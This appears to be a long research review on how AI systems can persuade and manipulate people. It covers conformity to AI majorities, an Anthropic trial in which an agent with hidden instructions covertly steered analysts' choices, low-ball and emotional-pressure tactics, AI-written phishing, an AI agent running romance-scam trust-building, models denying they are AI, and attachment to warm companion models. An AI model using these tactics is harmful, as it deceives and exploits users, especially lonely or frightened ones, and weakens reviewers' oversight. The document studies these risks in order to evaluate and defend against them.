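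A single dissenter weakens conformity much more, reducing it to between 5% and 10%. Conformity drops substantially even if the dissenter gives a different wrong answer. It also depends on who is in the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a paper on conformity among language models, cites a 1990 experiment in which people conformed publicly on 58% of trials when the majority belonged to their own group and on only 8% when it belonged to another. Someone who sees AI systems as outsiders might therefore feel little pressure from them.

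Stanley Milgram studied obedience by having an experimenter tell participants to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 65% of participants continued to the highest voltage. Haslam and colleagues (2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Burger's partial replication in 2009 stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment, but the difference could be due to chance.

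Seeing others refuse can also reduce obedience. Only 10% of Milgram's participants continued to the end after seeing two others refuse, although a single refusal made no reliable difference in Burger's replication. Obedience also fell to about 20% when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone. A chatbot is at least as remote as a voice on the telephone, and it lacks the setting of a university laboratory. It could still gain authority by passing on, or claiming to pass on, instructions from an employer or a government office.

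### Techniques for getting a yes

Salespeople and fundraisers use several smaller techniques to get people to agree to a request. Most have been popular for decades on modest evidence.

| Technique | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Start with a small request, then make a larger one | Average correlation of 0.15 to 0.17, or roughly d = 0.3; by one count nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one |
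| Door-in-the-face | Start with a request so large that people refuse, then make a smaller one | Agreement of 51% against 34% in a 2021 replication by Genschow and colleagues |
| Low-ball | Get agreement, then make the terms worse | Average correlation of 0.16 in a 2015 meta-analysis by Burger and Caputo |
| Reciprocity | Do a favour first | Mixed; in a 1997 experiment by Burger and colleagues, the effect had shrunk a good deal after a week |
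| Liking | Be likeable, then ask | Few direct tests of whether people comply more |

A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that the door-in-the-face technique makes people more likely to agree to a request but has no statistically significant effect on whether they follow through. An evaluation that measures only agreement would therefore overrate the technique. The petition experiments avoided this problem by counting only completed signatures.

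Low-balling probably has the most direct use for an AI system. Burger and Caputo's results amount to multiplying the odds of agreement by 2.47, so if 30% of people would accept the final terms when they heard them at the start, about 51% would accept them after first agreeing to better ones. An agent that books travel could get approval for a £200 fare and then return with a fare of £230. The technique works best when the same person makes both requests and the change is small, as in this example. The effect of reciprocity is harder to predict, because an assistant does its users many favours but they may not feel that they owe software anything.

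### Majorities made of AI agents

An operator can add any number of AI agents to a conversation and have them all argue for the same conclusion. Whether this persuades people depends partly on why they conform. Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, which means going along to avoid standing out, from informational conformity, which means treating other people's answers as evidence. People have less reason to feel embarrassed in front of AI agents, so informational conformity probably matters more in this setting.

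*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) supports that expectation. Participants answered questions with help from a panel of AI advisers, and they relied more on the majority's answer when more of the panel agreed. The effect was strongest in a task about people's incomes, where participants were more likely to think the AI was knowledgeable. Social pressure may have contributed, since in some tasks the participants who reported feeling more of it also relied more on the majority.

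Treating agreement among advisers as evidence is sensible only if they are independent. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and all three agree, the answer is right about 93% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always give the same answer, it is right 70% of the time, the same as with one adviser. Few users know which models a panel uses, and an operator who wanted to mislead them would have no reason to tell them.

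*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups of people and agents that had to agree on a shared description. When agents were a smaller part of the group, people resisted wording they thought had come from an AI. This resistance faded as the share of agents rose. At the highest share, people adopted the AI's wording most readily, but they were also least satisfied with the result and most aware that the AI had led the group. So people may go along with a majority of agents without changing their minds, as many of Asch's participants did. But a description is a matter of convention, and people lose little by accepting different wording.

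### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic published a more direct test of deference, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026. In it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All 50 had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to extend or close a subsidised advisory service. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4% but hadn't defined productivity.

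The analysts therefore had to make four choices that had no single right answer, and each could move the estimate by several percentage points. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who went with the agent on each:

| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
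| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms enrolled in the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option as well as the data allowed, without lying, falsifying data or hiding unwelcome results. It could change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. A fifth coin flip set its view on the final recommendation.

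The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four kinds of decision combined. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin had picked the option. The paper's main estimate is 72 percentage points, which expresses the same result in another way. Call the two options in a decision A and B. When the agent favoured A, 86% of analysts chose A. When it favoured B, 86% chose B, which leaves 14% who chose A. The difference in A's share between the two arms of the trial is 86 − 14 = 72 points. With arms of equal size, the general rule is:

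difference between arms = 2 × share choosing the agent's option − 100

The rule still holds if one option is more popular. If 96% of analysts followed an agent that favoured A and 76% followed one that favoured B, the average would still be 86%. In the first arm 96% of analysts would choose A, and in the second 24% would, again a difference of 72 points.

If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the 72-point effect means that the coin flip determined 72% of decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and the agent favoured that choice half the time by chance. Those 14 points plus the 72 give the 86% of decisions that matched the option the agent favoured. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is very large.

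### Persuaded, or just going along

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39% of all decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which comes closest to pure deference. In the other decisions, some analysts may have considered the agent's argument and found it good. KIberblick compares the pattern to anchoring.

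The analysts had already stated a preference in only 38 cases. When the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 percentage points. If the agent disagreed in about half of the 38 cases, the true switching rate after disagreement could be between about 40% and 80%. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code for the plan, then recommended a different approach on two of the decisions, which the analyst accepted.

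After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (This 77% is unrelated to the 77% of decisions in which the agent spoke first.) More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts who had followed the agent every time were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

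Some of the analysts may have known that the agent had influenced them, although press coverage took the 15% as evidence that they had no idea. The questions asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people explaining a choice normally give the reason for it and leave out the colleague who suggested that reason. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) also reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, although none suspected a coin flip. Still, the explanations show that a manager who reads an analyst's reasons can't tell whose judgement they reflect, and asking the analyst wouldn't reliably help.

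### The final recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. The paper estimates the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's view made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The result is inconclusive, since a trial of this size would miss the cutoff more often than not even if the true effect were 17 points. Analysts may also have become more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that 23-point difference also missed the cutoff (p = 0.110).

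Most of the influence had come earlier, so this finding is not reassuring. The analysts' four choices usually determined whether their estimate fell above or below the board's threshold, which left little to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A human who signs off only on the final recommendation would be checking a conclusion that the agent had already largely determined.

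### How far the trial generalises

A sample of 50 people is large enough to establish an effect of 72 points but too small to show who resists it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, a minor weakness given the size of the main result.

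A more important limit is that both options were always defensible. An analyst who followed the agent lost no accuracy and saved time, so following it was reasonable. The agent was also useful. Another 11 recruits chose to work without AI, and 6 of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 (6%) who used it. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes against 65. Because this group was self-selected, the agent may not explain the whole difference, but its users still had good reason to trust it.

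The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and no real cooperative depended on their advice. Familiarity protects people less than one might expect, although someone who has worked with crop data for ten years probably has firm views on how to measure a yield. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents received listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it influenced those of undergraduates. Most of the agents denied this influence, while the students admitted it. Paying Franzen and Mader's participants reduced conformity by about a quarter, so real consequences might shrink the 72 points without bringing them near zero.

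Another objection is that Anthropic told the agent to take sides, while ordinary assistants get no such instruction. But models also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. In the trial, the coin flips made different agents push in different directions. In ordinary use, one model would push thousands of analysts the same way, and readers would mistake the result for agreement among independent experts. IT之家 reports that the researchers also worry about this in AI safety reviews.

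The trial can't show that people would follow an agent into a bad decision, but Sabour and colleagues' experiment with a hidden objective suggests that many would and that they would still be satisfied with the advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the version published in September 2026, in which 86.5% of people making emotional decisions said the adviser with only a hidden objective was helpful, compared with 87.2% for the honest one.

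### Arguing less with a machine

People may follow AI advice partly because they see no point in arguing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They all chatted with a language model instructed to argue against their initial view, but some believed they were chatting with another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

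Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed in advance or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When another person disagrees with us, we often try to change their mind and rehearse our own reasons as we do. People who don't expect to change the AI's mind may not try, and so lose the protection that rehearsing their reasons gives them.

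Laws and company policies that require chatbots to identify themselves stop people from mistaking a machine for a human, but on this evidence the label may also lower people's resistance to persuasion. The experiments don't justify hiding the label, since the topics were trivial and people may argue harder about abortion or their own savings. It might be better to have the assistant ask for the user's objections before it continues. If Tomaino is right about the cause, telling people that the model will change its answer when they make a good point should also help, and that would be easy to test.

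It is less clear how this fits with the mixed groups that resisted AI wording when agents were few. People may prefer a human's suggestion to a machine's when both are available, but a private chat offers no human suggestion. The two sets of experiments also measured different outcomes, with one testing whether people adopted a phrase and the other whether they changed an opinion.

### When the advice is wrong and the stakes are high

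Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. They probably paid less attention to areas the software hadn't marked, where their own skill mattered most.

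Six readers is a very small sample, and people selected for high scores tend to do worse the next time even if nothing else changes. A current model might also catch more of the difficult cancers than this much simpler software did. The finding is still worth taking seriously because it contradicts the usual assumption that a tool can only add to an expert's ability. Average results could hide the problem, since help for weaker readers can offset harm to the best ones.

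Expertise seems to help more when the agent's work contains mistakes that a person can find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while taking a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they completed less of the test as a result.

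That could be consistent with the Anthropic trial, in which expertise made no reliable difference. Knowing statistics helps someone notice a faulty calculation, but it helps much less in choosing between two sound methods when an agent argues well for one of them. If this is right, experts will catch a careless model more easily than one that steers them through choices where no option is clearly wrong. This explanation is still a guess, because one study had only 20 people and the other had 50.

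Experiments with hypothetical purchases and invented farms are weak evidence of what a doctor or a safety reviewer does when a mistake could kill someone. High stakes give experts a reason to check more carefully, but they often come with heavy workloads and tools that are right nearly every time, both of which encourage people to stop checking. Experts are also slow to learn that a tool is bad, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more.

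### Testing deference

Deference to AI advice scores very high on exploitability, at least when people have no firm view about a decision. Nobody has measured how long the analysts kept the agent's preferences, though a report or policy based on them can stay in use for years. Harm ranges from none, when both options are sound, to a missed tumour or the release of a dangerous model. On current evidence, false majorities of agents look less powerful than deference to AI advice, and techniques such as door-in-the-face look weaker still.

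Evaluators can begin without human participants. They can give an agent the same open-ended task many times and record how often it makes the same choices, as in the run that produced the 91% figure. They can also count how often it volunteers the best argument for the option it didn't choose. In the Anthropic trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it.

A trial with people should fix the two largest gaps in the existing one by recruiting people who know the subject and making some of the agent's preferred options worse than the alternative. Half the participants should write down their own choice before the agent gives its view. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest this safeguard, and also suggest having agents present the best case for each side. If writing down a choice first halved the agent's effect, the share of decisions that match its preference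 would fall from 86% to 68%. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 80 people per group if each makes one decision.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) is a good model for testing deference in work where errors matter most. It gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and measured how far the experts' revised marks were from the fair one. Evaluators could similarly plant errors in AI summaries of medical scans or safety tests and count how many the reviewers catch. The staff who approve AI models for release would be especially useful to test, because a misaligned system would have the most to gain from their deference.

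A test of false majorities can wait until evaluators have run these trials. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used a suitable format, in which people chatted with three AI agents over four rounds and recorded their opinion and confidence after each. The agents either all opposed the participant, split two to one in the participant's favour, or began with one dissenter whom the others gradually joined. Another group should talk to a single agent that makes the same arguments at the same length, to separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of hearing more argument. To compare pressure from AI with pressure from people, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) put each participant on a video call with six people who gave scripted answers, four of whom always spoke first.

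## Emotional pressure and fraud

People who follow an adviser usually have time to ask questions, even if they don't. Fear, guilt, anger and urgency make people less likely to stop and ask. In experiments, emotional appeals change people's attitudes and behaviour only modestly on average. Fraudsters who use the same emotions still take billions of dollars a year, because a scam can make money even if almost everyone ignores it.

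### How strong feelings change a decision

Fear draws attention to a threat and to whatever promises to end it. A woman who hears that a thief is emptying her bank account thinks about saving the money and gives little thought to whether the caller really works for the bank. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that guilt also disrupts other thoughts and pushes people to make amends, partly because doing so relieves the feeling. People tend to feel guiltier when they have hurt a friend or relative. Anger tends to make people more certain and readier to take risks, so an angry person may see no reason to check. Urgency, as in fake phone calls, leaves less time to check.

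*Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting traits from temporary conditions such as time pressure, multitasking and interruptions, which can vary from one day to the next. Someone who would usually spot a scam may miss it between meetings on a busy day.

Emotion can also keep people from seeking help. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes this effect in sextortion, where criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. Shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from telling anyone, so nobody can advise them against giving in.

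### Fear and guilt appeals on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest analysis of fear appeals, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Messages that stressed a danger had an average effect of d = 0.29 on a mix of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. At that size, about 61% of people who get the message score above the control group's average. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The analysis also can't confirm that fear itself caused the change, because only 71 of the studies measured how afraid people felt.

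Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could do something effective about the danger, and when they recommended a single action instead of a lasting change of habit. Many scams meet both conditions, since the fraudster asks for just one payment and promises that it will solve the problem. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But much of this research concerns health advice, such as vaccination or cancer screening, that usually benefits the people who follow it, so it is an imperfect guide to how people respond to fraud.

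Guilt appeals are weaker. Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), using a measure nearly identical to d. That average combines how guilty people felt and what they did about it, so it isn't an estimate of compliance. Peng and colleagues also cite experiments in which guilty people responded well to subtle cues about making amends but could feel coerced by an explicit demand, such as a request for a donation.

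The well-known emotional technique of telling one named child's story, which charities often use, may not work at all. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found in 2007 that people give more to an identifiable victim than to a statistic, but Maximilian Maier and two colleagues retested this in 2023 and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that the type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in the results, and at most 0.3% allowing for chance. Feldman, one of the two colleagues, adds that an earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects had found a correlation of only 0.05, which fell to 0.002 after correction for publication bias.

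An AI system would therefore gain almost nothing by describing one suffering child instead of a thousand. The experiments only compared two kinds of appeal with each other, so sad stories may still raise money.

### Few victims, large losses

A small average effect is weak evidence that fraud would do little harm. Suppose a romance scam succeeds with one target in 10,000 and takes $40,000, about the average loss per complaint for such scams. That is a loss of $4 per person contacted. If a guilt appeal persuaded an extra 5 people in 100 to give $10 to a worthless charity, the loss would be 50 cents per person contacted. For the same number of people contacted, the scam would do eight times as much financial damage with one five-hundredth as many victims.

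The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Losses per complaint vary enormously between types of crime:

| Type | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint | Share of losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 1.0% |
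| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 | 2.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency scams, which the FBI describes as long-term schemes that combine psychological manipulation with an appearance of legitimacy. Scammers who pose as officials or technicians more often use sudden fear, and their victims lose less on average. The costliest frauds against individuals seem to rely more on trust and hope than on fear.

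AI-related complaints account for $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims can report only the AI use they recognise, and the FBI warns that many don't realise how far AI may be involved. The label could also include cases where AI did no persuading, such as a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI. Even where a fraudster did use AI, the victim might have lost the money without it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm AI caused. Scams that use a relative's supposed distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, account for only about $5 million of the $893 million.

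Money is also an incomplete measure of the damage. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025. The 11,316 from people under 20 involved total losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 each, which hardly reflects what those teenagers went through. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, found that victims of financial fraud in Spain reported worse health and lower life satisfaction even after modest losses. It also identified studies from Asia linking fraud to a higher risk of suicide among older people.

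### AI-written phishing

Phishing emails try to get the recipient to open a harmful link or reveal private information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email by the share of recipients who pressed the link:

| Email | Pressed the link |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI with no human help | 54% |
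| Written by AI with human corrections | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, and human corrections made almost no difference, so a system could write a different email to each of a million people without anyone editing them. But a click is only the first step towards a loss. The FBI received more complaints about phishing and spoofing, a related kind of impersonation, than about any other crime (191,561), yet the average loss was only about $1,100.

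*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-written phishing emails based on people's public social media posts. Participants rated them slightly more realistic on average (4.17) than a separate group rated ordinary phishing emails (3.77). Across 35 of the AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of -0.49), which may help explain why such emails work.

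Personalisation may therefore matter more for phishing than for political persuasion, where it added less than half a point. An email has to look as if it belongs in someone's inbox before they will consider the request. The evidence is thin, though, because it compares one set of ratings with another, and people rating emails for a study may be more alert than people clearing their inbox at work.

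### An AI agent in the scammer's place

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner, then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking who had been forced to run scams. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money.

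All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mostly to draft, polish and translate messages. The FBI's AI-related complaints account for 7.3% of investment losses, and the interviews suggest that this figure is too low. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

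Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, texted with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same general plan, and all the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

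Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). Reliability ratings also favored the AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human's. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One praised it as a good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive".

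The result for trust is stronger than the one for compliance. The compliance percentages amount to about ten people against four, a gap that is statistically significant under a standard exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have found one more useful. The human partners were beginners who did the task as part of their regular jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The trial shows that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week and get people to comply with a small request, but not whether it would do better than a professional scammer.

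Existing safeguards did not help. Three commercial models instructed to pose as a person never disclosed that they were AI when asked, in 20 attempts at each of five questions. Content filters also failed on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats, but only 2% of the romance conversations, and all of those flags were false alarms about innocent remarks. Each message in a romance-baiting conversation is friendly, so a filter that checks one message at a time misses the scam.

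### Loneliness and later fraud

Fraud is becoming more common among older Americans. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) found that 5.0% of participants in a large national survey in 2008 reported fraud in the previous five years, compared with 10.2% in 2022. The question didn't define fraud, so some participants may have counted failed attempts. People over 60 filed 20% of the FBI's complaints in 2025 but suffered 37% of the losses, and 63% of the losses to romance scams, surely in part because they have more savings to lose.

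Lonely people seem to be at greater risk, and a few studies followed people over time to see whether the loneliness came first. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *INTERPERSONAL DYSFUNCTION PREDICTS SUBSEQUENT FINANCIAL EXPLOITATION VULNERABILITY IN OLDER ADULTS*, questioned 26 adults aged 50 or older every two weeks for six months. When someone became lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, their vulnerability to financial exploitation was higher two weeks later. Vulnerability did not reliably predict later loneliness, which makes an effect in that direction less likely, but a study this small could easily have missed one.

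Sur, DeLiema and Brown (2021), in *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization*, used repeated surveys of older people in the Chicago area to simulate the effect of everyone having low loneliness and high well-being. Susceptibility to scams fell only slightly, though it fell more among people who were divorced, widowed or had never married. The study measured susceptibility with questions such as whether people usually listen to telemarketers (Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, *Lonely Seniors are More Vulnerable to Fraud*), so the result does not show a change in actual losses.

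Sur and colleagues found that people with more social support reported more fraud, the opposite of what they expected. Friends and family may help people recognise that they were defrauded or make them more willing to admit it, and the fraudster may also be one of them. Loneliness is therefore a plausible risk factor with some support from longitudinal studies, but its effect on actual losses is uncertain.

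### Whom paid volunteers leave out

Most persuasion trials recruit crowd workers, who complete online tasks for small payments. These workers are used to reading instructions closely, and many have taken part in experiments that misled them. They also know that the request comes from a researcher and that their savings are safe. A recent widow who rarely goes online is unlikely to be recruited.

A representative sample would still understate the danger, because scammers choose their targets. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers looked for people who were wealthy, lonely and unsuspicious, and soon dropped the rest. Suppose 2 people in 100 are highly susceptible, a fifth of them would pay, and nobody else would. The success rate in a trial with ordinary participants would be 0.4%. A fraudster who could pick out the susceptible people would succeed with 20% of them, a rate 50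 times as high. An AI system could do much of this screening by talking to people.

Paid volunteers can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. They may agree to a small request because they want to be helpful or think it is part of the study. Payment also hides how many people would otherwise never have replied, as it did in the trials of political chatbots.

Evaluators could find higher-risk participants with a short questionnaire. Leguizamon and colleagues tested one with six questions about people's worries and confidence over money. Among people with scores in the highest third, 12.5% reported fraud within the next few years, compared with 1.9% in the lowest third. Only 19 of the 304 people reported any fraud, so these rates are rough. The score also couldn't identify individual victims, since seven out of eight people in the highest third reported no fraud. Researchers could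 still use it to recruit a group in which fraud is several times more common, and report that group's results separately.

### A harmless request in place of a payment

Emotional manipulation in fraud scores low on exploitability when averaged over everyone, but very high on harm. It can also score high on persistence because, as in the Arup fraud, the loss remains after the deception ends.

Researchers can use installing an app as a stand-in for making a payment, as long as they don't treat the two as equal. A 46% installation rate doesn't mean 46% of people would invest with a stranger. The rate is better for comparisons, such as whether a newer model gets more people to install the app than an older one, or whether a warning halves the number of installations.

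A larger trial should have every partner ask for the same thing for the same reason, and compare the AI with experienced salespeople instead of beginners. Researchers could separate the effects of different emotions by randomly adding a deadline, a frightening reason or an appeal to guilt, and giving one group a plain request. They should record how long people take to agree and whether they check with anyone first, since pressure is supposed to make people decide faster and skip checking. If 18% agree to a plain request, the trial would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32%. That rise is half the gap that Gressel and colleagues found.

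Evaluators can first measure how readily a model uses emotional pressure. They can give it a sales target and a simulated customer who is lonely or frightened, then have graders read the whole conversation. Graders should count false deadlines, appeals to guilt and, above all, attempts to stop the customer from consulting someone else, because honest sellers rarely need to do that.

Trials with lonely people are harder to justify, because the deception can hurt even if the request is harmless. Gressel and colleagues screened participants for distress, monitored the chats and told everyone the truth at the end. No participant came to harm, but one wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Someone with no other friends might have been much more upset. Until researchers know more about that risk, they could test brief, urgent requests on lonely volunteers who have agreed in advance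 to a simulated scam, and limit week-long false friendships to people who are not lonely.

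## Attachment, flattery and compulsive use

Companies that sell AI companions earn more from subscriptions and advertising the longer a friendship lasts, whereas a romance scammer keeps one up only until the victim sends money. General-purpose assistants have also become warmer.

People may keep returning to an AI for different reasons. Some grow attached to a conversation partner that is always available, and some enjoy its agreement and praise. Use can also become a habit if the best replies arrive unpredictably, like payouts from a slot machine. Randomised trials with AI have found signs of attachment and measured how agreement affects people. The argument that unpredictable replies make AI use habitual still relies on research into gambling and social media.

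### How many people use AI for company

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% or so all used AI companions, about four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship.

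Surveys of adults give similar figures. Among American adults who are online, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). In Britain, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and most used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

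A definition that broad could include someone who once asked ChatGPT about a break-up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. Many people have tried AI for company, but the risk of dependence probably falls mainly on the few per cent who use it every day.

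### A month with a friendly AI

The best evidence on attachment comes from the British trial that Gausen summarised, in which people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Kirk and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal activations, which users can't override as easily as written instructions. The warm versions joked, talked about themselves and took an interest in the user. The team randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one version, to personal or political conversations, and to a model that either could or couldn't remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

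| Measure | Warm models compared with cold ones (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believed that AI is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (within the range of chance) |

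The appeal of warm models faded with time. They led cold models by 11 points on engagement in the first conversation and by only 4 in the twentieth. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with warm models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people with an addiction can crave something they no longer enjoy much.

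Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. This figure isn't a measure of how common dependence is, because about a quarter of people would fit that description if liking and wanting each went up or down at random. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When people talked to a warm model about personal matters instead of a cold one about politics, it was one more for every 11.

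Even a clear rise in wanting isn't enough to show dependence. The trial measured feelings, intentions and one small act: spending extra time on a farewell when the study ended, which 44% of people did. It didn't test whether people who wanted to cut down could.

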